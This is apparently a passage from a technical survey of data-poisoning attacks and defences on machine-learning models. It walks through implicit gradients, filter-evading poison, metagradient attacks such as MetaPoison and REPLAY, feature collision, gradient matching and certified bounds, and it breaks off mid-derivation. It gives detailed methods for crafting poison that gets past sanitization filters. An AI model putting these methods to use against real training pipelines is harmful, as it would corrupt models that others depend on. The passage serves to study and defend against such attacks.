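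Mei and Zhu first attacked a support vector machine trained on 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a label for good or poor quality. The attacker's target model was one that made alcohol look like the only measurement that matters. As a baseline, Mei and Zhu moved each wine to the nearest position where the target model would have no hinge loss on it. Both attacks produced the target model, the baseline with an effort of 515 and the gradient attack with 370.

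Logistic regression has no reserve points, so every training point has some effect. For a point x with label y, the factor ∂f/∂x in the implicit formula is

−y · s · I + s(1 − s) · x wᵀ

where s is again the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, I is the identity matrix and w is the weight vector. Both terms contain s, so moving an example that the model already classifies with great confidence accomplishes little.

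The logistic regression experiment used 4,601 emails, each described by 57 word and character frequencies. The attacker wanted the spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The obvious method, setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email, required an effort of 390. The gradient attack required 232. It lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail, so that the word no longer distinguished the two.

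The reductions in effort are 28% and 41%, but neither attack was subtle. By Mei and Zhu's definition, an effort of 370 on the wine data means that the squared changes add up to 7,400, or about 4.6 per wine. They scaled each measurement to a standard deviation of 1, so the typical wine moved by about two standard deviations, mostly in alcohol. An attack is "optimal" if its effort is low for its goal, and the goal here was a very different model.

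### Influence functions

Analysts can use the same formula on honest data to find out which training examples a prediction depends on. Let ω be the weight of one training point z in the training objective, normally 1. Then

dθ̂/dω = −H⁻¹ · ∂J(θ̂, z)/∂θ

Statisticians call this the influence function, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. Removing the point means lowering ω from 1 to 0, so the formula estimates the effect of removal without retraining. An attacker who differentiates with respect to the point's features instead of its weight gets the implicit formula above.

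For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, or a trillion when p is a million. Koh and Liang avoid computing H by using its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much work as an ordinary gradient. From these products they can solve H v = ∂L/∂θ for v, where L is the loss on a test example. They need to solve this only once per test example, and a single dot product with v then gives the influence of each training point.

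Koh and Liang (2017) checked their influence estimates on logistic regression with ten classes of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, removed each in turn and retrained. The actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates. The estimates use the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, to account for how much a change in the parameters would raise the loss on the other training points. When they left H⁻¹ out, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the prediction, although many actually harmed it.

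The estimate gets worse when many points change together. In the ridge example, each point has an influence of 0.0625, and removing them one after another gives:

| Points removed | Predicted parameter | Retrained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0 |

The prediction uses H = 4, but the true Hessian falls to 3, 2 and 1 as points are removed, so the same gradient moves the minimum further. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term for this reason. In linear models, the term brought estimates for groups closer to the results of retraining. Poisoned points usually come in groups, so an attacker who retrains after every small step gets a more reliable result than one who computes all the influences once.

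Defenders use influence functions too. To protect models that summarize text, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the most influential 20% to a second filter based on meaning. With a shortlist that large, influence serves as a coarse first screen. Genuine but unusual examples can also have a large influence.

### What is lost without convexity

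When the training loss is not convex, the equation f = 0 also holds at saddle points and poor local minima, so it no longer identifies the model that training will produce. If training stops early, f isn't zero, and the attacker is differentiating an equation that the parameters don't satisfy.

The Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues. The loss then curves downward in some directions, and the formula gives the wrong sign there. Koh and Liang handle this by replacing the loss around the trained parameters with a convex quadratic approximation. They found that the resulting estimates were still informative for a small convolutional network, but the guarantee for convex learners no longer applies.

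Even a convex learner can have a singular Hessian, H. Suppose that two features are identical in every training example and the learner has no penalty. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, so H has no inverse and the learned weights have no well-defined derivative. A penalty of 0.001 makes H invertible, but the inverse multiplies any push on the difference between the two weights by 1,000. A tiny change to one feature of one example could then move the weights a long way, and the linear estimate would hold only over a very short distance.

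### Poison that passes data filters

An optimized poison point often lies far from the normal data, where a filter can catch it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five common filters:

| Filter | Points it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
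| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those far from the main directions in which the data vary |
| Nearest neighbour | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

In the main experiments, the attacker added 3% poisoned data to the training set of a linear support vector machine. The defender then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the learner's settings.

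The attacks put many poisoned points in almost the same place. A tight cluster evades the nearest-neighbour filter because its points are close to one another, and it makes the model more likely to fit the poison, which helps against the loss filter. Clustering also does little to weaken the attack, because the poison enters the equation f = 0 only through the sum of its gradients. A point with hinge loss contributes −y · x to that sum, so ten poisoned points of one class have the same effect as ten copies of their average. If the region that a filter permits is convex, the average passes too. Koh and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, two distinct points, one per class, can reproduce any attack on a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression if fractional numbers of copies are allowed.

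They compared three ways of placing the points:

- The influence attack follows the implicit gradient of the test loss and projects each point back into the region that the filters permit.
- The KKT attack chooses the final parameters first and then looks for poison that makes f zero there.
- The min-max attack repeatedly adds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, provided that its loss under the chosen final parameters is low.

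Choosing the parameters first saves the attacker a great deal of work. In the ridge example, suppose an attacker wants to lower the parameter from 0.75 to 0.5 by adding a point at x = 1. Putting θ = 0.5 into the equation gives 3(0.5 − 1) + 0.5 + (0.5 − y) = 0, so the attacker finds y = −0.5 without training a model. The hard part is choosing parameters that do damage and that a little poison can produce. Koh and colleagues take test examples that the clean model fits badly, flip their labels, add copies of them to the clean data and train on the result. The trained model is an advance estimate of the final one, so the attacker can also require the poison to have low loss under it, which helps the poison get past the loss filter.

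On the Enron collection of emails, where the clean spam filter had an error rate of 3%, the attacks reached the following error rates against whichever filter worked best:

| Attack | Test error | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 17,000 s |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 s |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 1,700 s |

The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one to use a GPU, because every step requires solving a new problem involving the Hessian. It was too slow for the larger IMDB film review dataset, where the other attacks raised the error from 12% to 29%. The 3% budget amounts to about 124 emails or 750 reviews. Clustering made a large difference to the influence attack. A basic version that optimized each point separately, and used a simpler method for rounding word counts, reached at most 11% error against the loss and SVD filters.

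The loss filter remained useful when the attacker was wrong about the learner. Koh and colleagues tested one defender who made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent instead of training to the optimum, and another who used logistic loss instead of hinge loss. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage in both cases, while the other four filters did not. The attacks were also less effective when the attacker didn't know the test data and used the training data instead. Error fell to 10.9% for the influence attack, 16.5% for the KKT attack and 19.0% for the min-max attack.

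The attacks did less damage on two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, than on text. Earlier work had proved that the L2 and slab filters limit the harm on these image tasks. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text data are easier to attack because they have more dimensions and the classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open. They tested each filter separately, so the results don't show how much a defender could gain by combining them.

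With the L2 filter in place, stronger regularization generally increased the error, even though it limits the influence of any single point, because the model became less able to fit the clean data and the poison at the same time. Demontis and colleagues had found that poisoning works better against weakly regularized models. Their attacker faced no filter and their training sets were small relative to the number of features, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

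### Stealthy poison for regression

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the stealthy attacks from the previous section, which don't target any particular filter. The poison made up as much as 45% of the training data. For linear regression, they tested these defences:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Trains on the subset of points that the model fits best | Good with little poison, poor with a lot |
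| SEVER | Removes points with unusual gradients | Similar to TRIM |
| Proda | Fits many small random groups and keeps the best resulting model | Similar to TRIM |
| Huber regression | Gives less weight to large errors | Poor on three of the four data sets |
| DUTI | Looks for labels that conflict with a few trusted items | Good, except on Boston house prices |
| BayesClean | Removes points outside the model's range of uncertainty | Best of those without trusted data when poison exceeded 20–30% |

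TRIM, SEVER and Proda all look for points with large errors or gradients, so they can fail when enough poison shifts the fitted line that the genuine points have the larger errors. In one synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poison when the poison share reached about 24%, even though the defender knew exactly how many points to remove.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian regression that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If the poisoned points are inconsistent with the clean data, the estimated noise grows and the accepted range widens. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess how many points to remove.

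This comparison probably makes BayesClean look better than it is. The researchers set the competing defences to reject 40% of the data whatever the true share of poison, so when there was little poison, they had to discard many genuine points. That setting may explain some of the cases where a defence did more harm than good. Also, no attacker designed poison against BayesClean, and the history of defences against adversarial examples suggests that such a test could change the result. DUTI's good results are easier to explain, because poison in the training set can't alter the trusted items.

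They also attacked small neural networks with two hidden layers, where the defences generally did worse than on linear regression. Computing each gradient with the implicit formula would have required training the network to convergence first, so they instead differentiated backward through a limited number of training steps.

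## Gradients through neural network training

Implicit differentiation assumes that training ends at a point where the gradient is zero, but neural network training rarely does. However, training is a sequence of small steps, most of them differentiable, so an attacker can apply the chain rule through the whole run, as backpropagation does through the layers of a network.

### Training as a chain of steps

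Let z be the numbers that the attacker controls, such as the pixels of the poisoned images. Let sₜ be the state of training after t steps, meaning the parameters and anything else that the optimizer carries forward, such as momentum. Each step computes the next state from the current one and the data:

sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z)

After T steps, the attacker evaluates an objective L on the final state s_T. The poison influences L through every step that uses it, so the derivative is a sum over steps:

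dL/dz = Σₜ Aₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂z

Here ∂hₜ/∂z is the direct effect of the poison on one update, and Aₜ₊₁ is the derivative of L with respect to the state just after that update. The attacker starts from A_T = ∂L/∂s_T and works backward:

Aₜ = Aₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂sₜ

The sum dL/dz is the metagradient, which some researchers call the hypergradient.

The ridge regression example from the previous section, with three training points at (1, 1) and a penalty of 1, shows how it differs from the implicit formula. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 turns θ into 0.6θ + 0.3 at every step. Starting from θ = 0, the learned parameter and its derivative with respect to the first point's input x₁ are:

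| Steps | θ | dθ/dx₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | +0.100 |
| 2 | 0.480 | +0.100 |
| 5 | 0.692 | −0.018 |
| 10 | 0.745 | −0.109 |
| 20 | 0.750 | −0.125 |

The implicit formula gives −0.125, which is correct only for a long training run. Early in training, a larger x₁ makes θ rise faster, but later it lowers the θ needed to reach the target. If the victim stops after two steps, an attacker who relies on the implicit formula moves the point in the wrong direction.

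An attacker could also carry the derivative forward while training runs. This requires tracking a separate derivative for every number in z, and 1,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels contain about 3 million numbers. The backward method handles them all in one pass, but it needs the states in reverse order.

Storing every training state takes a lot of memory. A network with 10 million parameters and momentum needs about 80 megabytes per state, so 2,000 steps take 160 gigabytes. Software that also stores the result of every arithmetic operation needs far more. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits.

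### Running training in reverse

One way to save memory is to store only the final state and undo the training steps one at a time. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to poisoning. Its algorithm reverses each step of gradient descent by adding back the gradient that the step subtracted.

The reversal is approximate, because the algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters instead of the earlier ones, which it doesn't have yet. In the ridge example, undoing the second step takes θ from 0.48 to 0.372, but its value before that step was 0.3. If training has converged to 0.75, the gradient there is zero, so the reversal stays at that point.

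Momentum makes it possible to reverse training exactly, except for rounding. The optimizer moves the parameters by a stored velocity, so subtracting the velocity recovers the earlier parameters, and the gradient at those parameters then gives the earlier velocity. With momentum of 0.9, each step multiplies the velocity by 0.9, and rounding the result discards about 0.15 bits of information per parameter. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) stores only this lost information, which reduces memory by a factor of 200. However, Engstrom and colleagues point out that the method requires a fixed-precision number format that large-scale training doesn't support.

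Muñoz-González and colleagues reversed between 60 and 200 steps of training in most of their experiments. On spam detection with 100 training emails, poisoning 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the error of a network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. On handwritten digits, making less than 6% of the training images poisonous almost doubled the error of logistic regression. In another test, the attacker wanted the classifier to mistake 8s for 3s, and less than 4% poisoned images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

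Ten poisoned images among 1,000 only slightly raised the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, while the same attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers concluded that deep networks seem more resilient "at least in this simple case", and named the lack of a fuller evaluation as the main limitation of their work.

### Looking two steps ahead

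Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went in the opposite direction and differentiated through only two training steps. Their attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog, and may make slight changes to photographs of dogs in the training set, which keep their correct labels. To update the poison, the attacker

1. takes a partly trained network and makes a copy;
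2. trains the copy for two steps on data that include the poison;
3. measures how far the copy is from calling the bird a dog;
4. differentiates this measure back through the two steps.

The attacker averages the result over 24 networks at different early stages of training. The most advanced has made about 24 passes through the data, while the victim makes 200. Between updates, each network trains for one more pass through the clean data. After the last stage, it restarts from new random parameters.

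Two steps can be enough if the effect of a change fades quickly. In the ridge example, when the look-ahead starts at the trained value of 0.75, two steps give a derivative of −0.08, five give −0.115 and ten give −0.124, so the error shrinks exponentially. But starting at θ = 0 gives +0.10, which has the wrong sign for the final model. An attacker who used only untrained networks could therefore be misled, which is one reason to include partly trained ones.

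The attacker uses many networks because they don't know the victim's random starting parameters or the order of the victim's data. Huang and colleagues found that poison made with a single network at one stage of training worked on that network at that stage but failed on new networks. They argue that a short look-ahead also helps poison work on new networks, since an exact gradient for one long run fits the random details of that run.

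MetaPoison made 500 poisoned images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, in about six hours on one graphics processor. Each pixel could change by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, plus a small shift in colour. It then tested the poison on new networks trained from scratch, six for each of ten target photographs. The networks gave the target the attacker's label in 40–90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Poison made on one architecture often worked on another. Google's commercial image-training service, whose methods are secret, produced models that misclassified the target more than 15% of the time when 0.5% of the data were poisoned.

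Altering 1% of the training data required the attacker to control a tenth of all the dog images, because all the altered images came from that one class. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues also tried spreading the poison over all ten classes. This required poisoning 10% of the data and succeeded 40–50% of the time.

### Replaying training from saved states

Gradients through two training steps suit an attack on one photograph, but Engstrom and colleagues wanted the exact gradient through a complete training run. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few training states and recomputes the others by repeating parts of training. It works only if training is deterministic, so the software must repeat the same shuffling and random crops each time.

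For 1,000 steps and a branching factor of 10, REPLAY works as follows:

| Stage | Training steps | States in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Train once to get the final model | 1,000 | The final one |
| Repeat the run, saving every 100th state | 1,000 | 10 |
| Repeat each block of 100 steps, saving every 10th state | 10 × 100 | 10 at a time |
| Repeat each block of 10 steps, saving every state | 100 × 10 | 10 at a time |

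REPLAY starts with the last block of 10 steps in the last block of 100. It computes the derivatives for those 10 steps, deletes their states and moves to the previous block. It stores about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and in total it runs as many training steps as four complete training runs.

With T steps and a branching factor of k, REPLAY stores about k · log_k(T) states and takes 1 + log_k(T) training runs. For 1,000 steps, k = 2 would require about 20 states and 11 runs, while k = 32 would require about 64 states but only 3 runs. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY on models with up to 2 billion parameters, mainly to select training data.

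### Why an exact metagradient can be useless

Many of the metagradients that REPLAY computed for ordinary training were infinite. As with the image purifiers described earlier, the chain rule multiplies the derivative by one factor per step. For gradient descent on a single parameter, the factor is 1 − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the curvature of the loss. In the ridge example the factor is 0.6, so the influence of early steps fades. If the curvature is negative, the factor exceeds 1. If the factor is 1.1 at every step, the product exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, after 931 steps.

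Even a finite metagradient can be correct and still not help the attacker. Suppose that the victim's loss depends on one poisoned pixel z as

L(z) = z + 0.01 · sin(1,000z)

Suppose the loss is z + 0.01 · sin(1,000z). It rises by about 1 when z rises by 1, and the ripples are only 0.01 high. But the derivative is 1 + 10 · cos(1,000z), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative about 47% of the time. An attacker who follows the derivative is almost as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Engstrom and colleagues found a similarly rugged surface for ordinary training when they plotted the loss on single test images while altering 1,000 training images in two directions.

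### Metasmoothness

The remedy is to change the training procedure until its result varies smoothly with the data. Engstrom and colleagues measure this property, which they call metasmoothness, without computing any metagradients. They choose a random direction v in the space of data changes and a small distance h, then train three models: one on the original data, one on data moved by hv and one on data moved by 2hv. Call the resulting parameters θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂. The score is

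Σᵢ wᵢ · sign(θ₁ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ) · sign(θ₂ᵢ − θ₁ᵢ), where wᵢ = |θ₂ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ| / Σⱼ |θ₂ⱼ − θ₀ⱼ|

It ranges from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that every parameter kept moving in the same direction when the data moved further. For example, suppose that three parameters change as follows:

| Parameter | First move | Second move | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
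| 3 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The score is 0.6. A parameter that moves up by 0.3 and then back down by 0.3 is as erratic as a parameter can be, but its weight is zero. The test also covers only one direction from one starting point. Even so, the score predicted well how far metagradient steps could raise a model's loss.

For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, several changes improved the score:

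- using a wider network and a suitable batch size;
- placing batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, before the activation function instead of after it;
- shrinking the output of the last layer by a factor of about ten.

The smooth version also uses average pooling instead of max pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a tiny change to the data can abruptly switch which value gets through, whereas average pooling always uses all of them. The most metasmooth networks were almost as accurate as the best ones.

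### Poisoning a whole classifier

With this smooth training procedure, Engstrom and colleagues attacked the overall accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They split the data into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker controls 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, and starts from the originals. At each iteration, the attacker

1. trains a new network from random parameters on the shuffled training set, including the current poison;
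2. computes the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images;
3. moves each poisoned value a fixed distance in the direction that raises this loss;
4. projects the result back to valid images and labels.

The attack uses projected gradient descent, but takes gradients through an entire training run instead of through a trained network. Accuracy on the test images, which the attacker never used, fell from 92.4% to 78%. Gradient cancelling, the strongest earlier attack, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same rules.

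A real attacker can't make the victim adopt a smooth training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the same 1,000 poisoned images into the training set of an ordinary version of the network. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the poison kept about 70% of its effect.

This attacker had a lot of freedom, though. The images only had to stay within the valid pixel range, with no perturbation budget to keep them close to the originals. The attacker also optimized the labels as probabilities, so a poisoned image could be labeled, say, 60% frog and 40% truck, while most image collections allow only one class per image. Rounding each label to a single class might weaken the attack. A person looking through the data might also notice the poison, whereas the *MetaPoison* images had tight perturbation limits and correct labels.

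### Do neural networks resist poisoning?

The 2025 result undermines a general claim of resilience but doesn't directly contradict the 2017 experiment, in which the attacker controlled 1% of a small set of digits rather than 2.5% of a large set of photographs. The 2017 attacker also optimized one point at a time, with fixed labels. The poisoned digits looked the same as the originals, perhaps because the search had barely changed them. Either a weak attack or a resistant network would have produced the 2017 result, and tests of defences against adversarial examples were often ambiguous in the same way.

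*MetaPoison* had already shown that networks trained from scratch are vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Lowering accuracy on all inputs is harder, because the poison has to outweigh the clean examples everywhere instead of near one photograph. According to Engstrom and colleagues, researchers had struggled to lower accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data they poisoned. Their own attack lowered accuracy by more than 14 points with 2.5% poison, while the best attack on a linear spam filter in the previous section lowered it by about 21 points with 3%. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but neural networks no longer seem unusually resistant to poisoning.

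### What the attacker still needs

Computing a metagradient requires several training runs, plus a backward pass through a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues also had to use 32-bit arithmetic and do without some of the specialized software that speeds up normal training. The updates to the poison must happen one after another, so adding machines helps only within each update. This is feasible for a small image classifier, but poisoning a large language model this way would take many times more computation than the developer has available.

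The attacker also needs to know the training recipe, at least approximately. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker knew all the clean training images and a smooth variant of the victim's network. The transfer test changed the details of the recipe but kept the data and the general type of network. *MetaPoison* provides better evidence of transfer to unknown recipes, but for an easier goal.

Random seeds turned out to be less of an obstacle, since an attacker can train with new seeds before each update. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also choose new starting parameters each time in their attacks on regression. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tests whether poison transfers between seeds when a defender poisons the signals of an industrial system so that an eavesdropper can't learn an accurate model of it. The eavesdropper's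 models were trained separately with independent seeds, and over 30 runs the poison degraded them more than random noise of the same size did.

### Bounding every model that training could produce

To get an upper limit on the damage from poisoning, a defender has to account for every permitted change to the data at once. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this by tracking a set that contains every parameter vector that training could reach. If a prediction is the same for every model in the final set, no permitted poison can change it.

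The simplest such set is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Suppose that an attacker can move one target in the ridge example up or down by 0.2. After a long run, θ must then lie between 0.70 and 0.80. At each step, the box method computes the range of possible gradients and subtracts it from the range of possible parameters:

new width = old width + 0.4 · old width + 0.04

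After ten steps, the true width is about 0.1, but the box is 2.8 wide. The guarantee is valid but too cautious, as with the ranges used earlier to certify predictions. This is because the method combines the highest θ with the gradient at the lowest θ, although no single run has both. Meaningful results therefore often require short training or large batches, which dilute the poison.

Mixed-integer programming avoids this problem by describing the training run with equations. Some of its variables can only be 0 or 1, for instance to record whether the attacker flips a label. A solver then looks for the largest and smallest value that each parameter can take. Sosnin and colleagues compared several versions on a classifier with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, of which the attacker could flip one label:

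| Method | Total width of all ranges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 339.7 | 2 s |
| Linear program | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Mixed-integer linear program | 16.6 | 9,020 s |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

The last row is exact, since for each limit there is a label flip that reaches it. But for ten parameters it took almost an hour, so all the larger experiments used boxes:

| Task | What training could change | Permitted poison | Guarantee |
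|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | A network with 50 hidden neurons | Slight changes to any or all examples | A useful limit on the error |
| Handwritten digits, reduced to 32 features | The whole classifier | Some flipped labels | Weaker than that of an ensemble of 3,000 models |
| Retinal scans | The last layer | Pixel changes of 0.02 in about 500 of 6,000 images per batch | No better than the accuracy before this training |
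| Steering angles from video | The last few layers | Small changes to a few hundred labels | A limit on the error that loosens quickly |

On the digits, the ensemble gave stronger guarantees in every test but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds. These experiments differ greatly from the CIFAR-10 attack, where the attacker could replace 1,000 images completely and training adjusted every layer. No one knows how much the best possible attack would reduce that network's accuracy.

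The guarantees also assume fixed starting parameters, data order and training settings. A defender who certifies a run with one random seed and then trains with another has no guarantee for the second model.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp et al., February 2026) represents the attacker's choices, the training run and the final test in a single mixed-integer program. Solving it finds the best possible attack and proves that no other attack does more damage, again for one fixed seed. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives lower and upper bounds on the damage, as with the attacks on logistic regression described earlier.

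The experiments used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. With 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove an attack optimal within an hour only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. On a regression task with 320 patients, it found an attack that changed 50 labels slightly and made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. Methods that bound the training run step by step, including the box method, could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on data sets this small.

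## Cheaper objectives for poisoning neural networks

Metagradients take a lot of computation, so many attackers solve an easier problem by holding fixed something that training would normally change, such as the network's features or parameters. The poison can fail if that part changes when the victim trains the network.

### Sharing the target's features

Developers often start from a feature extractor φ, a network that was trained on other data and turns an image into a list of numbers, and train only a linear classifier on those numbers. If φ stays fixed, an attacker can compute in advance where any image will lie in feature space.

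Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs!*, built a targeted attack on this, called feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to classify one photograph t of a plane as a frog. The attacker takes a picture b of a frog and solves

minimize ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖² over x

The φ term moves the poison onto the plane image in feature space, while the β term keeps it close to the original picture, so a person would still label it a frog. Attacks that keep the correct labels are called clean-label attacks. When the victim trains on the poison, the classifier's boundary turns until the poison is on the frog side, and the plane often ends up on that side too because its features are almost the same.

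Suppose φ computes a single feature, 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the plane's feature is 10 higher than the frog's. With β = 1, the best change to the frog picture is (1.15, 1.54), which closes 96% of the gap. But if the victim also trains the extractor and its weights become (4, −3), the same change no longer affects the feature. Less drastic retraining weakens the collision without removing it.

A different extractor causes the same problem, so *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) optimizes the poison over several extractors at once, normalizing the distances so that no single network dominates. A defender can also look for collisions, since the poison has a frog label but its neighbours in feature space are planes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes a filter based on this mismatch.

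### Matching the target's gradient

*MetaPoison* attacked networks trained from scratch by differentiating through two training steps. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, does without even those. The attacker trains a network on clean data and fixes its parameters θ. Let g_t be the gradient that would teach this network the wrong label for the target. The attacker slightly perturbs a small share of the training images, which keep their correct labels, until their average gradient g_p points in the same direction:

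minimize 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

A training step of size η on the poison changes the target's loss under the wrong label by about −η g_t · g_p, where g_t is the gradient of that loss and g_p is the gradient of the poison's training loss. The target's loss therefore falls whenever the two gradients are less than 90° apart, and the network learns the wrong label without training on the target. Near the end of training, the clean images' average gradient is close to zero, so even a little poison can determine the direction of a training step.

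However, the gradients match only at θ. A retrained network starts from different parameters and passes through others during training, and the same images have different gradients there. Once the poison has changed the network, the gradients of the clean images also start to reverse that change, and the objective doesn't measure whether g_p is large enough to outweigh them. The attack can still work in practice. According to Geiping, it was the first to cause targeted errors in modern networks trained from scratch on a poisoned, full-sized ImageNet.

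### Easy and hard targets

Researchers usually report an average success rate over randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) show that success varies widely between attacks. They used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and tried each of the nine wrong classes, with 1% poisoned data and eight newly trained networks per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks fooled all eight networks and 17.44% fooled fewer than 40% of the networks.

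They could partly predict an attack's success without running any attacks. They trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and checked each test image after every pass. They call an image's share of correct answers its ergodic prediction accuracy. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest accuracy and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

Some attacks on the low-scoring planes needed no poison, because a clean network already gave the plane the label the attacker wanted. But a network can give an image only one of the nine wrong labels, so this explains at most a ninth of the attacks on these planes and hardly affects the gap.

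A trained network's final confidence cannot replace this history. In one comparison, two groups of planes had average confidences of 0.9985 and 0.9999, but the attack succeeded on 46.8% of the first group and 90.5% of the second.

Target difficulty still matters when more poison is used. With ten targets in each group, 5% poison fooled the networks on hard targets 72.5% of the time, about as often as 0.1% poison did on easy ones (70.0%).

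The choice of wrong class also matters. Xu and colleagues measured the smallest single gradient step on a clean network's parameters that gives the target the wrong label. For eight of the ten true classes, the easiest wrong class needed a smaller step on average than the hardest.

Prediction accuracy separates the extremes but is a poor guide to how vulnerable a typical image is. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pattern reversed for one wrong class, with the attack succeeding in 65.6% of trials on the most consistent images and 25.0% on the least consistent. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn the data properly.

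Feature collision was designed for a fixed extractor, but when tested in that setting it succeeded on only 1.2% of the hard targets and 28.4% of the easy ones. Bullseye polytope, a later attack that centres a group of poisoned images on the target in feature space, reached 49.8% and 94.7%.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

To lower accuracy on all inputs, an attacker can choose the final parameters in advance, as a teacher chooses a target model. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, take a trained network and corrupt its parameters directly until it performs badly. They then look for poison that would make training stop at these parameters. Let g be the average gradient of the clean data at the chosen θ, g_p the average gradient of the poison there, and r the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean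 ones. Gradient cancelling solves

minimize ½‖g + r · g_p‖² over the poisoned inputs

The parameters θ stay fixed, so the attacker never retrains the network during the search. The method refines the KKT attack on convex learners described earlier and extends it to neural networks.

If the sum reaches zero, θ is a point where training could stop. For logistic regression, convexity guarantees that it is also a minimum. A neural network has many other such points, and a victim who starts from random parameters may end up at one of them. The search also rarely brings the sum to exactly zero.

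### How much poison logistic regression requires

For some choices of θ, no poison can cancel the clean gradient unless there is enough of it. Take a poisoned point with input x and label y, and let t = y(θ · x), which is positive if the model θ classifies the point as labelled. The point's gradient is −y · s · x, where s = 1/(1 + eᵗ) is the probability of the other label. Its component along θ, multiplied by the length of θ, is

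−t / (1 + eᵗ)

| t | Contribution along θ |
|---|---|
| −5 | +4.97 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 |
| 1.28 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.14 |
| 10 | −0.0005 |

A larger input makes the gradient longer, but it also makes the model more confident, which shrinks s exponentially. Setting the derivative of t/(1 + eᵗ) to zero gives eᵗ(t − 1) = 1, so t is about 1.28. The maximum is t − 1, or about 0.28, so no poisoned point can contribute less than about −0.28.

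For the gradients to cancel, their components along θ must cancel as well:

g · θ + r (g_p · θ) = 0

Since g_p · θ is an average over poisoned points, it can't be below −0.28 either. If g · θ is positive, this gives

r ≥ (g · θ) / 0.28

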